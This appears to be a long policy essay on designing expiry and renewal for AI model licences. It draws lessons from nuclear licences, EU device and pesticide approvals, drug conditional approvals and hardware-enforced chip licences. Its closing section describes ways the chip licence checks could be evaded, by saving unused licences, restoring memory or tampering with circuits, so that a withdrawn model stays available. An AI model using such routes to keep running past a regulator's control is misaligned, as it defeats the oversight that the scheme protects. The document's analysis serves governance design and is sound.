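Whether to renew a law is a matter of judgement on which people disagree. The Congressional debate over Section 702 involves the value of intelligence, the privacy of Americans and trust in the people who run the agencies, and no test could settle how to weigh them. Those who lose can reasonably say the decision was wrong, and will try to reverse it.

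An AI safety renewal would contain conditions of each kind. Some of the likely conditions are facts about the holder that the regulator can check easily, such as whether the developer has paid its fees, has current insurance and has named somebody responsible for the model. Another is whether the developer is running the model that the regulator approved. The regulator can record a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved weights, and a cloud provider can compare it with the fingerprint of the weights it is running. This resembles a certificate check, provided the developer does not do the comparison itself.

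Incident reports are harder to check. Software can confirm that the developer sent its report on time, but not that it is complete. That takes an audit, and an audit may miss an incident that the developer has concealed. But whether a report is complete is still a question of fact, so a regulator that finds a concealed incident can refuse renewal without arguing about values.

Inspectors can establish whether the developer encrypts the weights and restricts who can copy them, but whether those measures would keep out a foreign intelligence service is a matter of opinion. The experts on each side may work for people with an interest in the answer.

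Dangerous abilities are harder to check than they look. If the licence names a test and a pass mark, the result is a number and renewal resembles a certificate check. Someone has to choose the pass mark, but they can do so before any particular developer stands to lose its product, which is an advantage because the lobbying then concerns a general rule. However, tests go out of date. A developer can train its model to do well on a known test, and outsiders discover dangers that the test didn't cover. Each time the regulator changes the test or the pass mark, it has to make a judgement again, and by then it knows which companies will fail.

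The last condition is that the remaining risk is acceptable given the model's benefits. Judging this is much more like renewing a law than renewing a certificate, and the regulator will again hear more from the developer and its customers than from the people at risk. The tax credit for hiring was renewed despite the evidence against it, and a regulator might renew a model's permission in the same way.

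In the invented case from earlier, nearly all the conditions could be met at the end of June. The developer has paid its fees, the fingerprint matches, and the model still passes its original tests, because those tests missed the attack on the water utility. Software that based renewal only on these facts would renew the licence every time. The testers' finding in March matters only if the regulator is willing to add a new test or decide that the risk has become unacceptable.

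Some measures would make refusal more likely when the conditions for renewal need judgement. Bar-Siman-Tov recommends that every temporary law require a review of its effects and a report to the legislature before any extension. He complains that members of the Knesset sometimes get the data on the morning of the debate. An AI regulator could require this kind of evidence several weeks before it decides. It could also give the case to reviewers who had not approved the model before, since they would have no earlier decision to defend.

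A regulator could also refuse renewal in part, much as state reviewers can recommend continuing an agency with changes. If it hesitates to shut down a model with thousands of business customers, it may be willing to renew the licence only for uses that don't involve industrial control systems. A partial refusal would be less drastic and so more believable, but it would stop the attack on the water utility only if the developer could reliably prevent the forbidden use. Otherwise, the partial refusal would have the same effect as a full renewal.

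## Planning for late decisions and missed renewals

Even an issuer willing to refuse a renewal may not decide by the end date. The designer of the permission has to decide in advance whether it then stops or continues, and lawmakers often let it continue because the holder isn't at fault for the delay. An end date can also stop a sound service because somebody forgot to renew.

### Licences that outlive their dates

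Most US federal licences continue if the agency is late in deciding on a renewal. Under the *Administrative Procedure Act* (5 U.S.C. § 558(c)), if the holder has made a "timely and sufficient application" to renew, a licence for a continuing activity does not expire until the agency has made its final decision. If the developer in the earlier invented case had applied on time, the model would therefore stay on past June even without a decision from the regulator.

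Callahan (2024), writing for a federal appeals court in *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. USNRC*, quoted an older ruling that the rule protects licence holders "from harm associated with delays in agency action". But the rule also means that a licence with a pending renewal application no longer expires by default. The agency must act to end it, as it would to revoke it.

Indian Point 2, a nuclear reactor in Buchanan, New York, ran for almost five years past the end date of its licence while its renewal was under review. Its owner, Entergy, had applied for renewal in April 2007, more than six years early. Under its terms, the licence "shall expire at midnight September 28, 2013". In August 2013 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, told Entergy in a letter, *Indian Point Nuclear Generating Unit No. 2* (2013), that it would not finish the review in time and that the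 reactor could keep running on the old licence. According to Westfair Online, no US reactor licence had passed its end date before. The NRC issued the new licence on 17 September 2018, as it announced in *NRC Renews Operating Licenses for Indian Point Nuclear Power Plant Units 2 and 3* (2018). Opponents could prolong the review through a hearing on objections to the renewal, which stayed open until March 2017, but the reactor kept running during the review.

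During those five years, the NRC could still inspect the plant and revoke its licence. Entergy had also undertaken to carry out on schedule the safety measures that the renewal review had set for completion by the old expiry date.

Section 558(c) also slows revocation. Before starting proceedings, an agency must normally give the holder written notice of the facts that may justify revocation and a chance to comply. It can skip both if the holder acted wilfully or if "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". A regulator could probably use the safety exception against a model that helps novices attack water systems, but it would have to decide to do so, and the developer's lawyers could argue that the danger was not urgent.

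An agency can reduce the problem by requiring earlier applications, since it writes the rules on what counts as timely. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used to require applications only 30 days before a license expired. In 1990 it proposed three years, because it estimated that the technical review alone took about two. It later settled on five, partly to match another filing deadline. The history is in the NRC's *Pacific Gas and Electric Company; Diablo Canyon Power Plant* (2023), a notice that waived the five-year requirement for a plant in California.

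The plant's owner, PG&E, had applied for renewal in 2009 but withdrew the application in 2018, intending to close both reactors when their licences ended in 2024 and 2025. In 2022 California's legislature feared electricity shortages and directed PG&E to keep the plant open, but the five-year deadline had already passed. The NRC granted the exemption in March 2023, although the new timetable left it about 11 months to review the application before the first licence ended, and it normally allowed 18. Three non-profit groups sued, and Callahan's court upheld the exemption.

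The NRC renewed both licences on 2 April 2026, 17 months after the first reactor's end date. It had finished its safety evaluation in June 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Issues 100th Renewed License with Diablo Canyon Approvals* (2026), but it also needed proof that PG&E had certifications under coastal and water laws. Part of the overrun was therefore unrelated to reactor safety. An AI licence could also be held up by an unrelated missing form after the model tests are finished. Diablo Canyon also shows that regulators can come under pressure to relax a filing deadline, as they can with any other date. The NRC had already waived its filing deadline for at least three other plants.

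### Extensions in Europe

In 2023 the European Union faced thousands of late decisions at once. Medical device manufacturers with certificates issued under two old directives needed new ones, under stricter rules, by 26 May 2024. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), more than 21,000 old certificates were still due to expire by that date, about 17,000 of them in the last five months. By October 2022 the notified bodies that assess devices had issued 1,990 new certificates. They expected to have issued about 7,000 by the deadline and to finish in December 2027.

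Manufacturers were partly to blame, since many weren't ready for the new rules. The EU also couldn't add assessors quickly, because designating a notified body took 842 days on average. Manufacturers could no longer put devices on the market without a valid certificate, and doctors were warning of shortages. The Commission proposed an extension on 6 January 2023, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/607* (2023) took effect on 20 March. It gave higher-risk devices until December 2027 and the rest until December 2028. It also revived some certificates that had already expired.

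The extension had conditions, which makes it a better model than the American rule. According to the certification company DQS, a manufacturer had to apply for the new certificate by 26 May 2024 and sign an agreement with a notified body by September 2024. The device had to keep meeting the old rules, undergo no significant changes to its design or purpose, and pose no unacceptable risk. A manufacturer that did not plan to seek a new certificate therefore got no extra time, and nobody could use the extension to sell a substantially different product.

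Pesticide approvals, by contrast, were extended many times over many years. The Commission approves an active substance for up to ten years at first and can renew it for up to fifteen. If a renewal decision is late for reasons beyond the applicant's control, the Commission can extend the old approval. It did this in batches, with one regulation covering several substances. PAN Europe's *Lessons from recent EU verdicts on pesticides* (2026), a letter from a campaign group, notes that a batch in 2021 extended the fungicide dimoxystrobin for the seventh time. In 2023 the Commission decided not to renew it.

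Campaigners challenged the practice before the EU's General Court, which ruled on three cases on 19 November 2025. *PAN Europe v Commission* (2025) concerned the fungicide dimoxystrobin, *Pollinis France v European Commission* (2025) concerned another fungicide, boscalid, and *Aurelia Stiftung v European Commission* (2025) concerned the weedkiller glyphosate, whose manufacturer Bayer supported the Commission. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Plant protection products* (2025), the Commission may not extend approvals "on an automatic or systematic basis". The General Court ruled on dimoxystrobin even though the substance had lost its approval two years earlier, because it wanted to prevent the same thing from happening again. For an AI regulator, the useful part of the EU law is the condition that the delay must be outside the applicant's control. A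 developer that holds back test data until the last week should not get extra time because the review is late.

Within a month of the judgments, the Commission proposed approving most pesticides with no end date. This was probably not a response to the court, because such packages take a long time to prepare. The European Parliament's *Simplification and strengthening of food and feed safety requirements* describes the aim as making renewals faster and more targeted. foodwatch (2025), a campaign group that opposes the plan, pointed out that the Commission could call a substance in for review but would not have to. According to Agence Europe, governments in 2026 discussed a compromise that would limit first approvals to 15 years, except for low-risk substances.

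Dropping a date that nobody enforces frees reviewers to look at the substances that worry them, and it stops the public from expecting a review that isn't coming. But the pesticide reviews did sometimes end in refusal. PAN Europe, which opposes the change, counts 54 substances that have lost approval through the renewal process since 2011 because of risks to health or the environment. Regulators had not put 31 of them on the list of substances they hoped to replace. If that count is roughly right, a system that reviewed only substances already under suspicion could have missed more than half of the 54. It would be at least as hard to tell in advance which AI models need review.

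The Commission also wants to remove the five-year limit on medical-device certificates. According to the UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum* on the proposal, a notified body could still set an end date if it had justified grounds, and periodic reviews and audits would continue. But a certificate with no end date would remain valid even if a review were late.

### Certificates under the AI Act

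The EU's AI Act could soon have the same problem. Article 44 limits certificates to four or five years and does not keep them valid while the assessment for an extension is pending. If the notified body is late, the provider loses its certificate through no fault of its own.

The first certificates for stand-alone high-risk systems will also tend to expire around the same time. Providers that need a certificate will try to get one shortly before the duties begin in December 2027, and a four-year certificate issued then expires in late 2031. Assessors could be scarce even for the first round. At the pace of the medical-device scheme, an organisation that applied in December 2026 to become a designated assessor would be approved in about March 2029, more than a year after the duties begin.

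If many certificates were about to lapse, the EU would very likely extend them, as it did for medical devices. It would be better to write the conditions for an extension now than to draft them later in ten weeks, under threat of shortages. An extension could require an application six months before the end date, no significant change to the system in the meantime, and a delay the provider did not cause. The notified body could still suspend or withdraw an extended certificate, but this reduces the risk only if somebody is monitoring the system, and a notified body with a backlog of renewals may not be.

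The law firm Gleiss Lutz reports that, under a 2026 compromise on the AI Act, the Commission could limit the Act's application where medical device rules protect people equally well. If the Commission used that power for certificates, and the five-year limit on device certificates were also removed, an AI diagnostic tool could have a certificate with no fixed end date.

### When nobody renews

On 6 December 2018, customers of the mobile network O2 in Britain lost their data service because a certificate had expired in software that O2 had bought from Ericsson, the Swedish equipment maker. About 32 million people used the network, and O2 did not fully restore it until early the next morning. SoftBank, a Japanese operator that ran the same software, was down for about four and a half hours on the same day. Nobody had found anything wrong with either network, but both failed together because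 their copies of the software had the same end date.

Two weeks later part of the US government shut down for 35 days over a budget dispute, and many of the people who maintained its websites were sent home without pay. By 10 January 2019 Netcraft had counted more than 80 expired certificates on government sites, some of them at NASA and the Justice Department. Visitors to many of the sites could still click past the browser's warning, which is convenient but teaches people to ignore warnings. Other sites were configured so that browsers required a valid certificate, and visitors couldn't reach them at all.

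If Congress could not agree on a budget, a federal AI regulator might shut down. If it issued six-month licences with evenly spread end dates, about a fifth of them would come up for renewal during a 35-day shutdown. Section 558(c) would keep licences in force for developers that had already applied for renewal. Without such a rule, hospitals and banks would lose models whose licences expired while the regulator was closed.

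Software can prevent most forgotten renewals. A program that starts the renewal well before the end date and alerts someone if it fails would have been enough for O2 and most of the government sites. It can't help when the renewal needs an official's judgement and the official is away.

### Grace periods, early renewal and staggered dates

A grace period keeps a permission working for a fixed time after its end date. Unlike the American rule, it has a limit, so the issuer can't let a licence run on for five years by doing nothing. The added exposure depends on who gets the grace period. If every six-month licence gets an extra month, average exposure rises by a month, even when the issuer refuses renewal on the right day. If the extra month applies only when the issuer has not decided, and one decision in five is late, the average rises by no more than about six days. A refusal should therefore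 take effect at once. Holders will also plan around any grace period they can count on, so those that applied late shouldn't get one.

The issuer can reduce the harm further by limiting what the holder may do in the meantime. A developer whose renewal was late might keep its existing customers but not take new ones or release a new version. That would protect a hospital that relies on the model while giving the developer a reason to want a decision.

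Early renewal leaves time to correct mistakes. Web certificates that renew two-thirds of the way through their term need 50% more renewals, which takes little effort when software handles them. For an AI licence, the bigger drawback is that the regulator relies on older evidence. Suppose the developer must apply two months before a six-month licence ends, and the regulator considers only what was known on that day. If testers discovered the flaw in the model in mid-May instead of March, they would be two weeks too late for the June renewal. The regulator would first consider their finding at the end of October, and the licence would run until the end of December. Filing two months early would then add as much exposure to the flaw as giving every developer a two-month grace period. The regulator should therefore be allowed to use new evidence up to the day it decides, even if this occasionally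 makes the decision late.

The table compares these designs for a six-month licence. As in the earlier formulas, the event that should end the permission is equally likely on any day. The issuer never revokes the licence but refuses to renew it after considering the evidence.

| Design | Average exposure (months) | Longest exposure (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision on the end date, with all evidence | 3 | 6 |
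| One month's grace for every licence | 4 | 7 |
| One month's grace only if undecided, one in five late | 3.2 | 7 |
| Evidence closes two months before the end date | 5 | 8 |
| Licence continues until a decision, six months late on average | 9 | No limit |

The figures assume that lateness is unrelated to danger. But a dangerous model probably takes longer to assess, and its developer has more to gain from delay, so the third and fifth rows are likely too optimistic.

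Staggering expiry dates makes late decisions less common. If 60 models all get six-month licences on the day a law comes into force, the regulator has 60 decisions to make every six months and few in between. With ten due each month, the same staff have a much better chance of keeping up, and a mistake or a shutdown affects fewer models at once.

To spread the dates out, the regulator must make some of the first terms shorter or longer than the rest. Longer terms add up to five months of exposure in this example, while shorter terms require extra reviews in the scheme's first half-year, when its staff are least experienced. Shorter terms are still better for AI, because first terms should be short anyway. The riskiest models should come up for review first, as the EU arranged for medical devices.

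### Review deadlines that end in release

Reviews before release have the opposite default. The executive order of June 2026 does not specify what happens if the government needs more than its 30 days with a model. De Mooy (2026) noted in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that outsiders could not tell when the 30 days had started for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 or what would justify an extension. Because the scheme is voluntary, a developer could presumably release its model legally on the thirty-first day, but a company that had just seen the Commerce Department restrict a competitor's models might prefer to wait for permission.

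De Mooy proposed a maximum review period, after which release would be the default. To hold a model back for longer, the government would have to name a legal power and give its reasons. OpenAI went further in a blueprint for federal law published the same month. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the blueprint clause by clause. The blueprint would require the most capable models to undergo evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release, and if a lack of staff or equipment made it miss a legal deadline, the developer could deploy "without penalty".

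The best argument for release by default is that it stops an official from blocking a model by simply not responding. A deadline forces the official either to give reasons that a court can examine or to allow the release. It also gives the government a reason to hire enough reviewers, since the government will be blamed for whatever is released by default.

US free speech law may also require prompt decisions on licences. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that a court could treat a licence to release a model as a restraint on speech. Such a scheme must normally have clear standards and prompt decisions, allow the applicant to go to court, and require the government to justify a refusal. The courts haven't settled whether model weights count as speech, and Mark and Scher think they probably don't. They also note that a scheme that ignores the content of speech would not need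 these safeguards. Even if the safeguards applied, a duty to decide promptly is weaker than release by default, because a court could order a late agency to decide without itself allowing the release.

Khan objects that the rule "binds least when capacity is thinnest". A developer could release a model untested because several companies had submitted theirs in the same month. A draft bill in the House implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, and Khan expects the main shortage to be experts, whom the companies can pay more. A missed deadline matters less under OpenAI's version than under a true licence, since CAISI could not have stopped the model anyway. But the public would get the model before anyone had the findings that OpenAI wants developers to publish.

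Reviews of dangerous models are also probably more likely to run late, because strange results take longer to investigate. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and reviewers finish 90% of the safe models on time but only half of the dangerous ones. Nine safe models and five dangerous ones would then miss the deadline. If those models were released by default, more than a third of them would be dangerous, compared with a tenth of all models. A developer could make this worse by answering the reviewers' questions slowly, so the review period should start only when the application is complete and should pause while the developer owes an answer.

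Khan suggests a time-limited extension in place of automatic release. That seems right as a first step, if the reviewer must give written reasons and can extend only once. But the extension may also end without a decision, and what happens then should depend on whether anyone can undo the release. Release by default is tolerable if the model stays on the developer's or a cloud provider's servers and the government has a working revocation power, because the government can still withdraw the model later. A developer that plans to publish the weights should have to wait, with a right to ask a court to order a decision, because anyone can copy published weights and no later decision will get them back.

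A US licensing law would also have to reconcile this default with section 558(c), which protects only existing licence holders. If the law required approval before release but had no default for late decisions, a slow regulator would leave older models on the market, including any with known faults, and keep out new ones that might replace them.

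## Comparing the two designs in drug approval

The United States and the European Union let some medicines for serious diseases onto the market before the evidence is complete, provided the maker finishes the studies afterwards. An AI regulator would often have to decide on incomplete evidence too, because outsiders find many of a model's faults only after its release. The American permission, called accelerated approval, lasts until somebody ends it. The European one, called conditional marketing authorisation, lasts a year, and the maker has to apply to renew it.

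### Accelerated approval and Makena

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can grant accelerated approval if a drug improves a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The maker must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether the benefit exists. If the trial fails, the approval continues until the maker gives it up or the FDA withdraws it.

*Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (Witten, 2023) describes the procedure for withdrawing an approval when the drug's maker objects. The head of the FDA's drug centre notifies the maker of the grounds for withdrawal. The maker has 15 days to ask for a hearing and another 30 to submit its evidence. A committee of outside experts hears both sides and votes, and the FDA's leaders then decide. The trial's failure to confirm the benefit is a sufficient ground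 for withdrawal, so the FDA doesn't have to prove that the drug is harmful. But the FDA has to start the case, the drug stays on sale until the case ends, and the deadlines apply only to the maker.

Witten presided over the hearing on Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth. The FDA approved it in February 2011 because fewer of the women who took it in an early trial gave birth prematurely. The confirmatory trial had nearly four times as many patients and found no significant effect on premature birth or on the babies' health. The drug centre proposed withdrawal on 5 October 2020, and the maker asked for a hearing nine days later. The FDA took ten months to grant the hearing and another 14 to hold it, partly because the two sides argued over documents and procedure.

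Covis, which had bought the original maker, agreed at the hearing that the trial had not confirmed the benefit, but argued that it had enrolled women at lower risk than the early trial had. The experts voted 13 to 1, with one abstention, that the evidence did not show that Makena worked. On 6 April 2023 the FDA withdrew the approval with immediate effect, 30 months after proposing to. According to Fortune (2023), the agency had never before had to force off the market a drug approved on promising early data, because makers had always given in first.

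Congress simplified the procedure in December 2022, but the change did not apply to cases already under way, such as Makena's. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* describes the old process as lengthy and the new one as more streamlined, with faster appeals. Under the new process, an accelerated approval still continues if nobody acts.

### Conditional authorisation in Europe

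Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 507/2006* (2006), the maker must apply for renewal at least six months before the year ends and report on the studies it must still complete. A committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) then has 90 days to advise whether the drug's benefits still outweigh its risks, and the EMA publishes the advice. The maker can ask the committee to re-examine its advice. The Commission makes the binding decision, which the maker can challenge in the EU's General Court.

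The European authorisation expires by default only if the maker fails to apply for renewal on time. If the maker does apply, the regulation keeps the authorisation valid until the Commission decides. The stated aim is to keep medicines from leaving the market for reasons unrelated to public health. The American rule that kept the Indian Point reactor running works the same way. The two drug approval systems differ less than their terms suggest. In Europe a review starts automatically every year, whereas in the US somebody at the FDA has to decide to start one.

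Translarna, a drug for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, spent more than ten years on a renewable one-year permission. The Commission first authorised it in 2014. Skovlund (2024), a member of the EMA's committee, recounts in the slides *Fast to market vs robustness of data* that the first follow-up study left doubts, so the committee asked for another. The second study found no significant difference between Translarna and a placebo in how far patients could walk in six minutes. Records of patients outside the trials seemed to show a benefit, but the committee trusted the two trials more.

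The committee advised against renewal in 2023, and again in January 2024 after PTC Therapeutics, the maker, appealed. That May the Commission asked the committee to reconsider in light of new patient data and a recent court judgment (EMA, 2024). Duchenne UK, a patient charity, reports that the committee advised against renewal again in June and in October. The Commission refused renewal on 28 March 2025, according to EMA's *Translarna*. After the refusal, PTC Therapeutics (2025) told investors that individual EU countries could still find ways to allow the drug's use.

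Blenrep, a treatment for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, allows a closer comparison because the same confirmatory trial ended its first permission in both the US and the EU. The trial failed to show that Blenrep was better than an existing treatment. Its maker, GSK, began withdrawing it from the US market in November 2022 at the FDA's request, according to The Pharma Letter's *Multiple myeloma drug Blenrep authorization should not be renewed, says EMA* (2023). The European committee advised against renewal only in September 2023, and GSK asked for a re-examination. According to EMA's *Blenrep*, the Commission refused renewal on 23 February 2024, 15 months after the US withdrawal began. The European authorisation dated from 25 August 2020, so if each one-year term ran from that date, Blenrep stayed authorised for about six months after its last term ended. The US system, which set no end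 date, was faster here because GSK cooperated with the FDA but resisted in Europe.

The EU can also revoke a conditional authorisation before it expires. In January 2019 regulators announced that the cancer drug Lartruvo had failed its confirmatory trial. The EMA recommended revocation in April. Lilly, the drug's maker, had said the day before that it was planning to withdraw the drug, Brennan (2019) reported in *EMA Calls for Cancer Drug Withdrawal Following Negative Trial Results*.

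The Commission revoked the authorisation for Ocaliva, a liver drug, on 30 August 2024, and the holder challenged the decision in court. Five days after the revocation, the president of the General Court suspended it, much as a restraining order had protected some of DigiCert's certificates. According to EMA's *Ocaliva*, he cancelled the suspension on 26 November. The revocation then took effect at once, so the suspension had delayed it by about 12 weeks.

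The table shows how long each permission lasted after the first formal step against it, in the four cases where the maker resisted.

| Drug | First formal step | Permission ended | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makena (US) | Proposal to withdraw, October 2020 | April 2023 | 30 months |
| Translarna (EU) | Advice against renewal, 2023 | March 2025 | At least 15 months |
| Blenrep (EU) | Advice against renewal, September 2023 | February 2024 | 5 months |
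| Ocaliva (EU) | Advice to revoke, June 2024 | November 2024 | 5 months |

Four disputes are too few to establish a typical time. But the European revocation, even with a court case, took no longer than the faster of the two European refusals, so the end date did not obviously speed up withdrawal. Arranging Makena's hearing took longer than any entire European case except Translarna's.

### Counting withdrawals

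In its first ten years, the European system withdrew no conditional authorisation against the maker's will. EMA's *Conditional marketing authorisation*, a report on the period to June 2016, counted 30 such authorisations. The Commission had revoked or suspended none, and makers had withdrawn two for commercial reasons.

The record since then is only slightly different. In *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)*, Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont and colleagues (2026) followed all 26 cancer medicines that received conditional authorisation in those six years. By March 2025, ten had moved to a standard authorisation, 14 were still conditional, and two were no longer authorised. One of the two was Blenrep, and the maker of the other had asked to withdraw it. Based on the study's dates, the 26 medicines had passed about 73 anniversaries while conditional. The Commission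 could have refused renewal at each one, and did so once. Most of the drugs probably deserved renewal, so one in 73 is not the chance that the Commission would refuse a bad one, but it is low enough for a maker to treat renewal as routine.

Four of the 14 medicines were still conditional after their last study's original due date, one of them three years after. A late study doesn't mean that the drug fails, and the committee can change the timetable at each renewal. Each yearly review therefore lets the committee either enforce the deadline or extend it.

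American regulators and companies have ended more approvals than those in Europe. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* covers 167 cancer indications (approved uses of a drug) from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, 31 of them (19%) had been withdrawn. The European figure is two in 26, or about 8%, but it counts drugs rather than uses and covers a much shorter period.

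The fairest direct comparison is in Imperial College London's *95% of new cancer drugs are approved in the US before Europe*, which covers cancer drugs from 2010 to 2019. Three of 31 drugs with US accelerated approval had lost it, compared with one of 23 with European conditional authorisation. With so few withdrawals, the US rate would exceed the European rate by at least this much about 43% of the time by chance if both systems were equally likely to remove a drug.

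Two other studies took the 23 cancer indications that had lost accelerated approval in the US by April 2023 and checked whether Europe still allowed them. Cramer, Sørup and colleagues (2023), in *Withdrawn accelerated approvals for cancer indications in the USA*, found that nine had a European authorisation for a similar use. *Continued cancer drug approvals in Japan and Europe after market withdrawal* (2024) counted ten, out of only 12 for which makers had applied to the EMA. This is decent evidence that the EU keeps drugs with unconfirmed benefits for longer than the US does. It is weaker evidence about end dates, because an ordinary European authorisation is renewed only once, after five years, and some of the ten may have ordinary authorisations.

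None of these studies measured the time from a failed trial to the loss of approval, which is the exposure an AI regulator would care about. The median American cancer withdrawal came 3.8 years after approval. Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues give a European median of 4.5 years, but that is the time until a drug either lost its authorisation or gained a standard one, so the two medians should not be compared.

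### Other explanations for the difference

US withdrawals rose sharply while the default stayed the same. Cramer and colleagues found that 17 of the 23 withdrawals had come in the previous three years, after only six in nearly three decades. More approvals were in force by then, but Citeline's *Two Years In US Accelerated Approval Withdrawals* mainly attributes the rise to a push by the FDA's cancer centre to clear out approvals whose trials had failed or never finished. The new law came near the end of this push. By deciding to review its old approvals, the FDA thus achieved more than Europe did with yearly renewals.

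Most companies did not contest withdrawal. Mezher (2021) reported in *Industry-wide accelerated approval review yields four withdrawals* that Bristol Myers Squibb, AstraZeneca, Merck and Roche each gave up an approved use of a cancer drug after talking to the FDA. They could still sell those drugs for other cancers. Covis, which had only one approved use for Makena, fought withdrawal for two and a half years.

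The two systems also start with different drugs. Only 43% of the cancer drugs given accelerated approval in the US since 2015 later received European authorisation, according to the European Medical Journal's *EU Rejects Majority of US Fast-Tracked Cancer Drugs*. If the EMA turns away more of the weak drugs, it has fewer to remove later. The end date may reduce that number further by discouraging companies from seeking conditional approval. BioCentury's *Fewer obligations, increased uptake of Europe's conditional approval pathway* (2021) says that in the early years companies were thought to prefer a standard application because conditional approval came with yearly renewals and tighter deadlines for data. If the makers of doubtful drugs stayed away, a low withdrawal rate could partly be a success of the design. It could equally mean that some makers got permissions with fewer conditions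 through standard applications.

The regulators sometimes disagree about the evidence. In September 2023, BioWorld reported that the EMA's committee had backed wider use of the myeloma drug melflufen based on the same trial that the FDA was citing in seeking to withdraw it. The FDA withdrew the drug in February 2024, but it remains approved in Europe, and changing how long approvals last would not have removed that difference.

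Public funding also matters, because European governments decide separately whether to pay for a drug. In Spain, which Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues used as an example, the median wait was 2.4 years. Few Spanish patients would have received the drug through the public system during that time, so a slow withdrawal did less harm and an early one would have met less opposition.

### Licensing AI models on incomplete evidence

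Suppose the AI regulator in the earlier invented case copied the European rules and granted a one-year licence on 1 January. The developer must apply for renewal by the start of July, and expert advice is due about three months later. These deadlines are useful because somebody must publicly consider the March finding about the water utility by the end of September, even if the regulator would rather avoid it. But the regulator doesn't have to decide by 31 December. If it hesitates, or sends the advice back as the Commission did with Translarna, the model stays on the market.

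The drug record is thus evidence against a yearly licence that continues until the regulator decides. It doesn't test a licence that ends on its expiry date regardless, because neither system lets a drug's approval lapse when the regulator is late. Limiting the continuation would make the European design much closer to default expiry. With a three-month limit, Blenrep's authorisation would have ended in about November 2023, instead of lasting into February while GSK appealed and the Commission decided. But a good drug, or a good model, could then lose its permission while its maker was winning an appeal.

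Both drug systems in some form require companies to supply missing evidence by a deadline, and an AI regulator could safely copy this requirement. If a developer gets a licence before anyone has tested how its model behaves over long tasks, the licence should specify the study, its deadline and the result that would count as failure. The regulator should also have to publish a reason for moving the deadline. Even these terms won't prevent disputes, since Covis accepted that its trial had failed and still contested the withdrawal. AI developers will find it easier to dispute a result, because the tests are newer and experts agree less about what they measure.

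Drug regulators also get help that an AI regulator can't count on. Doctors cut back on several cancer drugs after negative trial results, according to *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval* (Craven, 2025). Some use therefore ends before regulators withdraw approval, since a patient gains nothing from a drug that doesn't work. A business whose AI model writes good software has no such reason to stop using it when testers show that it also helps strangers attack a water utility.

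## Putting end dates on AI chips and computing access

If a developer and its customers all want a model to keep running, the regulator needs another way to stop the machines. An independent cloud provider could shut them down, or the chips could stop working when their owner's permission ended. In January 2024, research teams led by Onni Aarne and Gabriel Kulp proposed doing the latter through offline licensing, in which an AI chip works only while it has a current licence signed by a regulator. The licence can arrive by email, so the chip never has to be connected to the regulator. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, then worked out the simplest version that a chip maker could deliver quickly, ideally as an update to chips already in use.

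### How a licensed chip works

Petrie's licence is a small file that states the number of clock cycles the chip may run for, the chip's identity, and the licence's own number. A clock cycle is the basic tick of a chip's circuits. The regulator signs the file with its private key. The chip's firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls the chip, contains the matching public key.

When the chip starts, the firmware looks for a licence in its memory. It checks the signature, that the licence is for this chip, and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before. If all three checks pass, the chip records the number, adds the licence's allowance to a meter and works normally while the meter counts down. At zero it halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it reports an error and does no more computing until somebody supplies one. Petrie's example licence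 allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in just under seven days.

The licence check is useless if the owner can remove it, so the chip must run only firmware that its manufacturer has signed. It must also refuse older firmware, which has a valid signature but no licence check. It does this by storing a minimum version number that can only increase. The chip also needs memory that the owner can't rewrite, because an owner who could restore its earlier contents could use one licence forever. NVIDIA's public documents suggest that its H100 chip already has these features, and Petrie guessed that a robust version would take about six months to develop.

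The secure memory may limit how short a licence's term can be. Petrie suggests recording used licences in microscopic fuses, which a chip can burn but not restore, and thinks that a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence burns one fuse, 100 spare fuses would last over eight years with 30-day licences, but less than two years with weekly ones. Petrie also suggests an alternative in which the chip produces a new request, containing random data, each time it starts, and the regulator signs a reply that works only for that request. The chip then needs no record of old licences, but its owner has to contact the regulator at every restart.

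### Counting use and counting time

A licence that ends on 30 June works only if the chip can determine the date. A disconnected chip has only its own clock, which the owner may be able to set back. Petrie avoids this problem by counting clock cycles, which every AI chip can do. The count roughly tracks how long the chip has been in use.

But a meter limits how much computing a chip can do without limiting when it can do it. An owner can leave a chip switched off with several unused licences and start it a year after the regulator stopped issuing new ones. Petrie proposes that the regulator send more licences only after the chip proves, with a signed report, that it has used its old ones. The owner can then save only the latest batch, but that batch still has no end date.

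*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes licences that unlock a set number of operations or memory transfers, after which the chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes budgets of this kind so that nobody can complete a training run above a certain size without renewed permission. A limit on operations suits a licence to train, because total computing largely determines how capable the model can become. It suits the water-utility case less well, because the harm there grows with time and the regulator would want an expiry date.

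### Ways around the licence

Petrie acknowledges that firmware can't protect a chip against somebody who opens it and interferes with the circuits. He argues that such attacks may need expensive equipment and delicate work, and that an attacker would have to repeat them on thousands of chips for a large training run. This is a reasonable argument about training, but running a finished model takes far fewer chips. A few dozen altered chips might keep a withdrawn model available to a small group.

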